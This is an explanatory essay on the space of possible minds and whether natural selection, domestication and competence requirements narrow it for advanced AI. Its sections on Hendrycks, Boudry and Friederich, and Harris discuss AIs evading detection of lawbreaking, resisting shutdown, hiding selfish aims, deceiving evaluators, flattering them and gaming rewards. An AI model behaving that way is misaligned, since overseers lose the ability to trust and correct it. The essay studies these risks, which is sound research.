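# The space of possible minds, and whether selection narrows it for advanced machine intelligence

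## What is the space of possible minds?

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist. Writers call it a space because they picture minds as closer together or farther apart depending on how similar their designs or behaviour are. It includes the minds of humans and other animals. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, also includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every form of artificial intelligence that someone might build.

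People who write about advanced AI mostly use the idea of a space of possible minds as a warning. They argue that humans fill a tiny region of the space, so human habits of thought are a poor guide to the rest of it, and nobody can say much about artificial minds in general. Others reply that only minds that can arise, compete and last will influence the future, and that those may form a smaller and more predictable set. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same few words differently.

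A possible mind, as the term is used here, is any information-processing system that could exist and would count as intelligent, whether or not anyone builds it. Shanahan, crediting the AI researcher Shane Legg, defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments. That ability comes in degrees, so the space of possible minds has no sharp boundary.

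### Three ways of drawing the space

The phrase comes from "The structure of the space of possible minds", a 1984 paper by the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Sloman thought it fruitless to ask, as philosophers long had, what separates things with minds from things without. In passages that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman argues that the space has no single major boundary but many internal breaks, and "not two but many extremes". Near one extreme are thermostats and the speed controllers on engines, which hardly anyone would call minds. He proposed to survey what different systems can do, such as recognising a face or solving a problem, and then work out which mechanisms give them those abilities.

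*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) takes several dimensions from Sloman's paper, including whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it can model other systems, whether it can postpone a goal, and whether it has motives about its own motives. A system may have one of these features and lack another, so the space is not a single scale from less mind to more mind.

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, later split the idea into design space, which contains the possible designs for behaving systems, and niche space, which contains the possible sets of requirements and constraints a design might have to meet. Several designs can suit one niche, as the diversity of life shows, and comparing them usually reveals trade-offs rather than an outright winner. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation,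 covers one small region of niche space, so a machine could pass it easily and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner. On this view, it makes little sense to call one mind better than another without specifying the niche.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted people to stop asking what "AIs" will do, as though AIs were one kind of thing. He mapped possible minds as nested regions of a sphere. All humans form a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in design. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than humans but are still recognisably people. The next region contains posthuman minds, which are whatever a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere is minds in general, including artificial minds too odd even to be posthuman.

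The whole sphere sits inside a larger space of optimisation processes, which find complex designs or effective strategies by whatever means. Natural selection lies in this larger space but outside the sphere, because it produces eyes and wings without being a mind. Yudkowsky tentatively places AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, there too. The map shows which regions contain which, but it has no axes or scale, and readers have to take the relative sizes on trust because nobody has counted what each region contains.

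Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted a definition that would support proofs. He treats a mind as a program that shows intelligence once it has a suitable embodiment, physical or simulated. Any program is a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a whole number, so the set of minds is at most countable, meaning no larger than the set of whole numbers. To show that the set is also infinite, Yampolskiy imagines a mind M with a favourite number N. A copy of M whose favourite number is N + 1 has different knowledge, so it is a different mind, and one can repeat this step for ever.

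The proof works, but only because it treats very small differences as enough to make a new mind. By that standard, a person who learns a telephone number becomes a new mind, which Yampolskiy more or less accepts. Infinitely many such minds could be a single mind for practical purposes. A second version of the proof adds a delay after each step of computation, one nanosecond in the first mind, two in the second, and so on. He points out that speed would at least matter in a contest, but the underlying ability to solve problems can stay the same. Neither version shows that infinitely many *interestingly* different minds are possible. Physics also gives a reason to doubt that the number is infinite. Yampolskiy notes that the largest embodied mind would lie at the physical limits of computation, and a bounded memory can hold only finitely many programs.

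Listing every mind is also difficult in practice. In principle, one could go through the whole numbers in turn and keep those that encode a mind. But by Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and intelligence would be such a property. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on each check, which ensures that the check finishes but makes some answers wrong.

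### Counting minds in bits

Yudkowsky's argument needs only a finite part of the space, the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. Many strings of bits encode no mind, so the number of designs is at most roughly two to the trillionth power, which has about 300 billion digits. One exception refutes a claim about all of these minds, so such a claim has about that many chances to fail. A claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that no minds do it.

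The argument hardly depends on the figure of a trillion bits. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same argument with a million bits, and Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes it with a billion.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader asked for a reason to believe that a space of possible minds exists at all. Another answered that it exists in the way the set of whole numbers does, as a useful abstraction. That seems right, but accepting that the set exists in this sense commits anyone to very little. Another complaint was that Yudkowsky had never said what a mind is. By this account, human brains count, evolution does not, and AIXI may or may not. A loose definition lets people defend any generalisation about minds by declaring that the exceptions are not minds. Yudkowsky had foreseen and mocked this move, but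 he offered no definition that would prevent it.

Yudkowsky began with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is nearly the same in animals, plants and bacteria because so many other genes depend on it. He argued that humans and petunias share this inheritance but two AI designs need not share anything similar, so the AIs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia. Phil Goetz objected that ATP synthase is a building block, and that two things can share building blocks without being much alike. *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu both contain the word "the", but that does not make *Hamlet* closer to the menu than to a foreign play. Goetz still agreed that the space of possible minds is very large.

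Another commenter challenged the counting itself with the claim that no mind of up to a trillion bits can tell, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. This claim has two to the trillionth power chances to fail, but a mathematical theorem rules out every one. The commenter admitted that the claim is also true of rocks, and so is uninformative about minds in particular, but suspected that more useful generalisations might exist. Yudkowsky's wording leaves some room for this, since he claimed only that minds exist with almost any "logically consistent property".

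A rule with many chances to fail is almost certain to fail only if the designs are something like independent draws, each with its own small probability of breaking the rule. But a rule that follows from logic, or from what it takes to be intelligent, holds in every case for the same reason, so the number of cases is irrelevant.

Even if mind designs can fairly be treated as independent draws, the argument applies only to claims about *all* minds. If only one in 2^(1 billion) trillion-bit designs lacked a property, the property would be nearly universal, yet about 2^(999 billion) designs would lack it. Arbital grants that people can still ask what most mind designs have in common. The size of the space suggests only that someone who dislikes a common property can perhaps find an unusual design without it.

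### What it would mean for the space to shrink

A filter is anything that lets some minds through and removes others, such as physical limits, the demands of competence, buyers' choices or competition. A filter's strength can be measured in bits. A filter that passes half of all designs removes one bit, and one that passes one design in 1,024 removes ten. In general, a filter that passes one design in 2^k removes k bits and leaves 2^(n − k) of 2^n designs.

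A billion-bit filter on the trillion-bit designs would be extraordinarily severe, since fewer than 300 bits are enough to pick out one particular atom in the observable universe. But it would still leave 2^(1,000 billion − 1 billion) = 2^(999 billion) designs, reducing the exponent by only 0.1%. If "the space shrinks" means that few designs are left, it is hard to think of a realistic filter that would shrink it.

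A forecaster does not need few survivors, however. It is enough if the survivors agree about something. Compare two artificial filters:

- The first passes only designs whose first bit is zero. It removes a single bit, and every one of the survivors has the same first bit.
- The second is a lottery that removes 999 billion bits. It leaves "only" 2^(1 billion) designs, but because it chose them at random they split almost evenly on every design choice.

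Only the weak filter supports a firm prediction about whatever passes it, even though the other filter is far stronger. So the number of bits that selection removes matters less than which bits they are and whether they determine anything an observer would care about.

The raw count is also misleading because different descriptions can produce the same behavior. Suppose a mind's program takes up a billion bits and the computer ignores everything after it. The remaining 999 billion bits can then take any values, so this one program has 2^(999 billion) descriptions, exactly as many as passed the billion-bit filter above. If that filter fixed the first billion bits, all the minds that passed would be indistinguishable from outside, but if it fixed other bits, they might be very different.

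One of Yudkowsky's commenters made the related point that a brain circuit can be replaced by any algorithm with the same inputs and outputs. Another replied that algorithms equivalent in this sense can differ greatly in the resources they use. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer, for instance, but with an exponential slowdown. Both points seem correct. Two designs that give the same answers may count as one mind for predicting those answers, but as two for predicting which will outcompete the other when energy is scarce.

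### Possible, reachable and lasting minds

Reachable minds are the possible minds that some real process could produce, whether evolution, training, engineering, or a mind's modification of itself. Sloman's discussion of trajectories through design space helps explain why a possible mind might not be reachable, at least from a given starting point. Some designs turn into others within a single lifetime, as frogspawn becomes a tadpole and then a frog. Sloman suspects that nothing one could do to a frog's egg would turn it into a giraffe. Evolution might get from frogs to giraffes over many generations, possibly by way of a simpler ancestral form, but he does not claim to know. He also raises the possibility that some designs, perhaps including the adult human brain, can grow but can't be assembled ready-made.

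People disagree about how much of the space human engineers can reach. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post expected the first general artificial intelligences to fall within a small region around human minds, partly because culture shapes a mind so much. The commenter argued that a clone of Einstein raised among wolves would be something like a clever wolf. The reply was that a wolf raised among Einsteins would not become an Einstein, because a mind needs the right machinery before it can learn from a culture.

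Lasting minds are the reachable minds that survive a long period of competition and hazard, either themselves or through their copies and successors. The definition includes successors because, as Yampolskiy observes, a mind that keeps improving itself arguably becomes a different mind, and on a strict reading no such mind would last very long. Successors matter most in the post-singularity period, the time after machines surpass humans in general and design their own successors. The limits of human engineering would then no longer determine which minds are reachable. Using the term does not imply that this period will come.

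Possible, reachable and lasting minds each form a set, and a set doesn't include probabilities. Describing a "typical" or "random" mind requires a probability distribution, which assigns each mind a weight. If the set is infinite, as Yampolskiy argues, the weights cannot all be equal, because probabilities must add up to one. Equal weights above zero would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. A limit of a trillion bits makes the set finite and equal weights possible, but nobody makes minds by choosing each bit at random.

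Real processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. A civilisation that produced a trillion new designs every second for a trillion years would get through about 2^105 of them, out of 2^(1,000 billion), and its method of choosing would determine which ones. A kind of mind can therefore be rare in the space and common in the world. Human minds are only a dot on Yudkowsky's map, yet Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 billion of them have existed. The number of possible designs of each kind therefore doesn't settle how much weight a forecaster should give that kind. Yampolskiy treats the distribution of minds as an open problem, including how evolution, drives and design choices affect their density in different regions of the space.

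### Goals

People most want to predict what a mind will try to do. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. The stock example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It need not be curious, but it would still have reason to do science whenever this led to more paperclips.

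The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Arbital distinguishes two forms of it. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, the design space contains some agent that pursues it. "Tractable" excludes self-contradictory goals, such as having a number of apples on the table that is both even and odd, and goals that no one could work out how to advance. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own workings. The only difficulty it faces is working out which actions achieve the goal, as anyone pursuing that goal would have to do.

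Arbital explains the strong form by imagining aliens who pay humans a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still eat in the meantime. If the strong form is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those people. The thesis requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design, not that every design suit every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on its computation, can only have goals that concern its own sensory data.

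The size of the space lends some support to the weak form, though Arbital admits that this very generic argument would work equally well for any other property of a mind. It does little for the strong form, which concerns whether a tractable goal can make an agent less capable. Suppose that wanting paperclips made an agent even slightly slower or more confused than its rivals. Paperclip maximisers would still be possible, so the weak form would survive, but the strong form would be false and competition could select against them. If the strong form is true, selecting for competence alone rules out no tractable final goal, though it may still change how common each goal is. Arbital is explicit that orthogonality leaves open what human researchers will want to build. It also leaves open which of the resulting minds will last.

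## When does natural selection act on machines?

Natural selection has the best-developed theory of all the filters that might narrow the range of reachable minds. It is a change in a population that happens because some inherited variants leave more copies than others. This definition doesn't require genes or living things, so it could apply to machines.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance), and different variants must spread at different rates (differences in fitness). Fitness here means only how many copies or successors an individual leaves, so a program that crashes every day is still very fit if it is installed on every computer in the world.

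A stricter version, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, adds that the trait must help cause the difference in copying. If the richest robot maker happens to paint its robots blue, blue robots may multiply even though their color doesn't help them get copied.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, gives the change in a population's average from one generation to the next:

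change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait) + average change in transmission

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so the first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with each parent counted once per offspring. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation in two steps. It first lets each type's share grow in proportion to its fitness, which gives the first term. It then lets offspring differ from their parents, which gives the second.

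Suppose 50 programs out of 100 can repair their own errors. Each self-repairing program leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one, so the next generation has 150 self-repairing programs out of 200, and their share rises from 50% to 75%. In the equation, the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5 and the covariance is 0.25. Now suppose copying errors remove the ability from a third of the self-repairing programs' copies. The second term becomes −0.25, which cancels the covariance, and the share stays at 50%. The share would still rise if the self-repairing programs had a larger copying advantage, and would fall if they had a smaller one.

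In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky draws two lessons from the first term. The term contains relative fitness, so a gene that saves a whole species from extinction does not spread by doing so, because it helps carriers and non-carriers equally. It also contains a covariance, which, unlike a correlation, depends on the size of the differences. A trait may perfectly predict which machines copy themselves faster and still hardly spread if they are faster by only one part in a hundred million.

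### How a small advantage grows

Suppose lineage A multiplies by a in every period and lineage B by b. After t periods A has grown from A₀ to A₀aᵗ and B from B₀ to B₀bᵗ. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio between them:

A/B = (A₀/B₀) × (a/b)ᵗ

If A and B start out equal in number and A's growth factor is 1% larger, the ratio of A to B after t periods is 1.01ᵗ. This ratio is 2.7 to 1 after 100 periods, 145 to 1 after 500, and about 21,000 to 1 after 1,000. By then B makes up about 0.005% of the total, although it may have grown in absolute numbers the whole time. If A starts out a million times rarer than B, A takes about 1,390 periods to become as common.

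The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts. Harris proves a more general result, in which fitness may vary from generation to generation. The outcome depends on each lineage's long-run growth rate, which is the geometric mean of its average fitness over time. If one lineage's long-run rate stays above the other's, its share of their combined population approaches 100%.

Disasters lower a geometric mean sharply, since a single zero makes it zero. In the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), each individual chooses between two actions, and the state of the environment, which is the same for everyone, determines which action allows reproduction. If one action works 75% of the time, an individual's sensible choice is always to take it. But a lineage in which everyone does so dies out the first time that action fails. The lineage that grows fastest in the long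 run has 75% of its members choosing that action and 25% choosing the other.

### Survival without copying

Persistence without reproduction is the survival of the more durable members of a set that makes no copies. In Yudkowsky's example, stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible on a given night, so a relatively large share of the stars in the sky are long-burning. But new stars do not inherit the features of old ones, so we should not expect stars to contain complex machinery that seems designed to keep them burning.

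This kind of survival can sort a population severely. In a population of a million machines, half might have a 1% risk of destruction per period and half a 2% risk. After 1,000 periods, about 22 of the safer machines would remain on average, and almost certainly none of the others. The ratio of expected survivors, about 26,000 to 1, is close to the ratio for growing lineages. But this process destroys nearly all the machines, whereas a population that copies itself can replace its losses.

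Selection by survival alone cannot create a trait that no member had. The survivors are a subset of the original members, so if the members do not change, every trait among the survivors was there at the start. A trait's share can rise from one in a million to 100%, but not from zero. Perfect copying does not remove this limit. In Lo and Zhao's model without mutation, a population with no carriers of the best behaviour never acquires it.

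Cumulative selection can achieve more than a single round of selection because it repeatedly copies designs, with new variation in each round. Suppose a useful mechanism requires 100 two-way design choices to be right. About one in 10³⁰ random designs has all of them right, so a single round of selection would need to start with roughly 10³⁰ designs. But if each right choice brings a small advantage of its own, designs with 51 right choices can become common, some of their altered copies will have 52, and so on. Picking the best of a million designs supplies about 20 bits of selection once, while cumulative selection can add more bits in every round. However, it requires the intermediate steps to be advantageous, and for some mechanisms they may not be.

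A durable machine could also, by learning or rewriting itself, gain traits that no machine had before. Those processes would produce the new traits, and survival would only affect which ones lasted.

### Copying fidelity and the number of generations

Yudkowsky was answering a prediction by Perry Metzger, who thought that selection pressure exists wherever competitors with limited resources pass on their characteristics, and that getting rid of it would be like getting rid of gravity. Yudkowsky asked how *much* selection pressure there would be.

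Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new corporations. But much of a corporation's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied, so its descendants may not resemble it much after several generations. The effects of selection then fade within a few generations. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene to last while it spreads. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and another gene that depends on it can then spread too.

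How far selection can push a trait depends heavily on how faithfully offspring inherit it. Suppose selection raises a trait by one unit per generation, but offspring keep only half of the accumulated gain. The inherited gain never exceeds one unit. If offspring keep 99% of it, the inherited gain levels off at 99 units.

The number of generations sets another limit. Yudkowsky estimates that even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, they would have evolved for at most ten generations. Tiny self-copying machines might copy with digital accuracy, but they would soon run out of material, and selection could then continue only if a large fraction of them kept dying to make room for new ones. If such machines consumed the whole Earth, they might not complete another generation before the Sun died. Designers could also prevent variation by making the copying exact. Yudkowsky concludes that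 complex adaptations evolve only with replication, substantial variation in traits and in reproduction, a lasting link between the two, accurate long-range inheritance, and frequent births, all sustained over many generations.

One commenter replied that a single round of selection can be enough to matter. If self-copying machines multiply until a separate circuit stops them, a machine whose offspring lack a working circuit could start exponential growth without any new complex structure evolving first. This seems right, and it limits the reassurance Yudkowsky's argument can offer. Slow or inaccurate inheritance makes it hard for selection to build a sophisticated trait, but losing a restraint may take only one change. Selection can also spread a dangerous trait that designers built in.

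### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions or soon will:

- **Variation:** He thinks it unlikely that one AI will leap far ahead while no others exist. Armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt systems to their needs.
- **Inheritance:** Developers modify earlier systems, and AIs can imitate one another. Even a system that a company trains from scratch usually reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.
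- **Differences in fitness:** People adopt and copy AIs that are accurate, cheap and efficient. They may also copy one that only *appears* useful, or keep one because switching it off would be too disruptive.

If Hendrycks is right, some selection is certain and only its intensity is in doubt. He expects it to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if many varied AIs exist, and if companies and countries compete hard. Several generations of AIs could also pass in a few minutes.

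He then argues that selection will favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The behaviour doesn't have to be selfishly intended. Male lions that kill rivals' cubs leave more offspring, whatever their motives. An AI agent that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so he expects it to generally perform better. He argues that companies that refuse to use such agents, or that insist on checking everything they do, will lose to companies that don't, so humans will hand over more and more decisions, including those about the next generation of AIs.

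Hendrycks also considers the mechanisms that produce cooperation among animals and humans. Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, works only while humans have something to offer. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they carry the same genes, would make AIs favour other AIs. Competition between groups rewards a group for including humans only if they make it stronger. Moral reasoning would help only if reason can discover moral truths, following them is good for humans, and AIs that know them act on them.

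AI systems probably meet the three conditions, because the conditions are easy to meet. The argument depends much more on the further claim that selection favors selfishness. In the Price equation, this requires a positive covariance between selfishness and copying, and the three conditions don't determine the covariance's sign. An agent willing to break the law has more options and can do better in a given situation, but it may still leave fewer copies if customers abandon every product they catch breaking the law.

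Another problem is that Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a power loom that displaces weavers is selfish too. Evidence that selection favours selfish machines in this sense is not yet evidence that it favours machines that resist being switched off.

### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they object that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then relies on a much narrower kind, blind selection, to predict that AI will be selfish.

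To separate the two, they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. A Darwinian space places evolving populations along several dimensions, with textbook cases of natural selection in one region and marginal cases elsewhere. The dimensions include:

- how accurately individuals copy themselves;
- whether small changes in design make small changes in fitness (a "smooth" fitness landscape) or large, abrupt ones;
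- how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck;
- whether specialised parts do the reproducing, as egg and sperm cells do in animals.

Empires that grow at their neighbours' expense are a marginal case, because they have no clear births. Most computer viruses are another, because they spread at different rates but do not mutate.

Boudry and Friederich think AI development also differs greatly from textbook cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix instead of branching like a family tree. Engineers can replace large parts of a system at once, while biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. Most important, people with some foresight create many of the variants and choose which ones to keep.

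That makes domestication a better comparison than life in the wild. In domestication, a breeder with foresight steers selection for their own purposes, and biologists usually identify it by asking who controls reproduction. Dog breeding satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Other breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" therefore does not mean "safe". An army could breed extremely lethal AIs that are fully domesticated in this sense.

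They think market competition need not change the result. Airlines and nuclear power companies compete, but customers' fears, regulation and legal liability made flying and nuclear power much safer over time. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its makers understand so little of how it works. But breeders shaped crops and animals for centuries without understanding genes, although their experiments sometimes went wrong.

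Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on what would happen if AIs "went feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and choose their own mates. They would expect AIs to strive for dominance and resist being switched off if the AIs copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) says that writing the paper brought their views closer together. Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AIs, though he still worries about other disasters, and Boudry takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously than before.

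### Can a breeder be fooled?

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply in an appendix. He argues that people who choose AIs under competitive pressure mostly choose what keeps them competitive, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection is of little use. If one developer selects against selfish traits, another can build fitter agents that have those traits. People may also come to depend on some agents too heavily to remove them.

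This is only a partial answer, because what keeps a company competitive still depends on what its customers want. Even an army that wants ruthless weapons wants them to obey. If customers can recognise and punish disobedience, competition among suppliers may even strengthen selection against it.

Harris's answer is better because it holds even if humans keep complete control of reproduction. In this model, humans allocate computing resources to the AIs they prefer. If deceiving the evaluators adds to an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability earns, selection favours both ability and deception. Suppose, for illustration, that people copy AIs in proportion to how useful they seem. An honest AI provides ten units of usefulness and seems to provide ten, while a deceptive one provides nine but seems to provide eleven. If they start in equal numbers, deceptive AIs outnumber honest ones by nearly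 14,000 to 1 after 100 generations, even though each deceptive AI is less useful.

The comparison with aircraft favours Boudry and Friederich partly because crashes are hard to hide, and breeders can select only on what they notice.

Boudry and Friederich discuss AIs that hide selfish aims to pass selection. They object that an AI would already have to be selfish to plan this, so the plan cannot explain where selfishness came from. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. The first objection works against deliberate scheming, but deception in Harris's sense needs no plan. People who reward answers they believe to be true will sometimes reward a confident answer that repeats their own mistake, and an AI can benefit from this without having any aims of its own.

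Still, a tendency to flatter evaluators is very different from a drive to dominate them, and Harris's result does not show that one leads to the other. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance at well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. That might help, but objective scores can have loopholes too. Hendrycks describes a program that learned to circle the same three targets in a boat-racing game because this earned more points than finishing the race.

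### When successors are made on purpose

In biology, the transmission term of the Price equation usually lowers fitness, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. A competent designer can make the term large and positive. Most of the change in a population may then come from how successors differ from their predecessors, and relatively little from some predecessors leaving more successors than others. Yudkowsky already held this view of corporations. People supply elaborate designs that would take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, and bankruptcy adds perhaps a handful of bits by removing some of those designs.

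Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. At the start, a few members already have the new best behaviour and the rest have the old one. In the Darwinian version, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the adapted lineage has to outgrow the other. In the Lamarckian version, members also learn during their lives and pass on what they learn. In the agent-directed version, members also generate several variants of themselves in each generation and keep the best.

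For example, suppose the probability that one of the two actions succeeds rises from 50% to 75%. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, an adapted lineage that starts a million times rarer than the other needs about 106 generations on average to catch up. If the other lineage learns, and each generation closes half of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the adapted behaviour, it closes 99.9% of the gap in ten generations. This works even if nobody had the right behaviour to begin with. Learning also weakens selection, because lineages that behave more alike grow at more similar rates.

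Part of this speed comes from the basic model's assumption that all learning and every new variant go in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. More search then takes the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Blind selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this error, which foresight introduced, but the correction may be slow.

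Harris models AIs that design their own successors as an endlessly branching tree of programs. Fitness need not rise in such a tree. If each program designs a single successor that is worse than itself, there is nothing to select among and fitness can fall towards zero. An AI that does poorly now may also win in the long run if its descendants are better designers. To prove that fitness approaches the highest reachable value, Harris has to assume that fitness is bounded and, roughly, that every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The second assumption is a form of inheritance. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and their responses to rivals.

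The same requirement bears on a disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics. Hendrycks says that any similarity between generations satisfies the inheritance condition, while Boudry and Friederich say that selection weakens when designers replace systems wholesale. Whether selection continues to act on a trait depends on whether that trait survives the redesign. A new architecture may keep none of the old program's code but still acquire its behaviors from the same training data, and selection on those behaviors could then continue.

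Boudry and Friederich expect self-improving AIs to plan their own evolution, and they see no reason why this should be any blinder than selection by human breeders. That is plausible for a single AI choosing its successors. But if several such AIs compete, their lineages may still grow at different rates however carefully each AI plans, and those differences change the lineages' relative sizes just as they do when no one plans. Unless something limits the competition, foresight doesn't protect an AI's lineage if the successors it chooses spread more slowly than its rivals'.

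## What must any capable mind have?

Natural selection needs a population of minds that copy themselves, but another filter applies even to a lone mind. Most possible programs achieve nothing, because they crash, run for ever or print noise. David Manheim's *Most Minds are Irrational* illustrates this with chess. If a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each of 40 turns and only one of them is best, only one way of playing in 30⁴⁰ (about 10⁵⁹) is perfect. A player can be good without being perfect, but random play falls far short of any useful standard. Brutus RND, a program that picks legal moves at random, only occasionally beats even the worst chess programs.

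Requiring competence therefore rules out nearly all possible programs. This helps a forecaster only if the remaining programs have something in common.

### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposed using mathematical proof to look for these common features. A selection theorem describes what kind of agent a process such as evolution, machine-learning training or the pursuit of profit will select for in a broad class of environments. It might cover which parts the agent has (such as goals and beliefs), each part's inputs and outputs, or how the parts relate to the physical system that implements them.

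A selection theorem may prove only that the best performers in some setting share a property, and leave open whether any real process would find them. One of Wentworth's examples is the Kelly criterion, which describes repeated betting settings where the most successful gamblers bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their money. As with competing lineages, the geometric mean growth rate determines who does best in the long run.

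Some of these theorems prove less than their reputation suggests. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is said to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state also fits this description, even though it hardly models the system.

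One reviewer of Wentworth's post liked the programme but doubted that "agent" was the right category. The base version of a large language model, before any further training, is powerful but doesn't look much like an agent with goals, so theorems about agents might not apply to it.

### A theorem about world models

Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its world, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices. The model is a set of estimated transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people also use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators.

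The theorem makes these assumptions:

- **The world** has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.
- **A goal** is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n.
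- **The agent** takes a goal and the history so far and picks an action, without randomising. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

Nothing here mentions beliefs, planning or the agent's design.

The proof turns each unknown probability into a choice. Suppose a robot can press a worn button, which opens a door with probability p. It must raise one arm and then press the button 50 times. It succeeds if it raised its left arm and the door opens at most k times, or if it raised its right arm and the door opens more than k times. Each attempt counts as two steps (getting to the button and pressing it, then seeing the right result) and raising the arm counts as one, so the goal has a depth of 101.

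When k is very low, a competent robot raises its right arm, and when k is 50, it raises its left. An outsider can give the robot the goal with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note the k at which it switches arms. An optimal robot switches near the median number of openings, which is about 50p. If it switches at 15, p is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

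A less competent robot may pick the worse arm when the two options are about equally promising, so its switching point is less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of p is at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For p = 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 50%, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. So even if the robot succeeds only half as often as it could, its choices reveal p to within 0.1. The bound is loose in this case, because a direct calculation from the binomial probabilities shows that the robot has to switch somewhere between 23 and 27, which puts the estimate between 0.46 and 0.54.

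Longer goals require more knowledge. At a depth of 10,001, the bound falls to 0.01. Even with a failure rate of 99%, it is 0.1 at a depth of 5,001. However, an agent could be very capable in this sense and still badly misjudge the probability of a rare event, such as an unlikely disaster. If p is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 50% is about 0.006, six times p.

Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. To open a door on the next step, a robot has to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no useful limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

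They also tried a simplified version of their procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

### How far the theorem reaches

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below one half. A robot that chose its arm by flipping a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but we could learn nothing about p from its choices.

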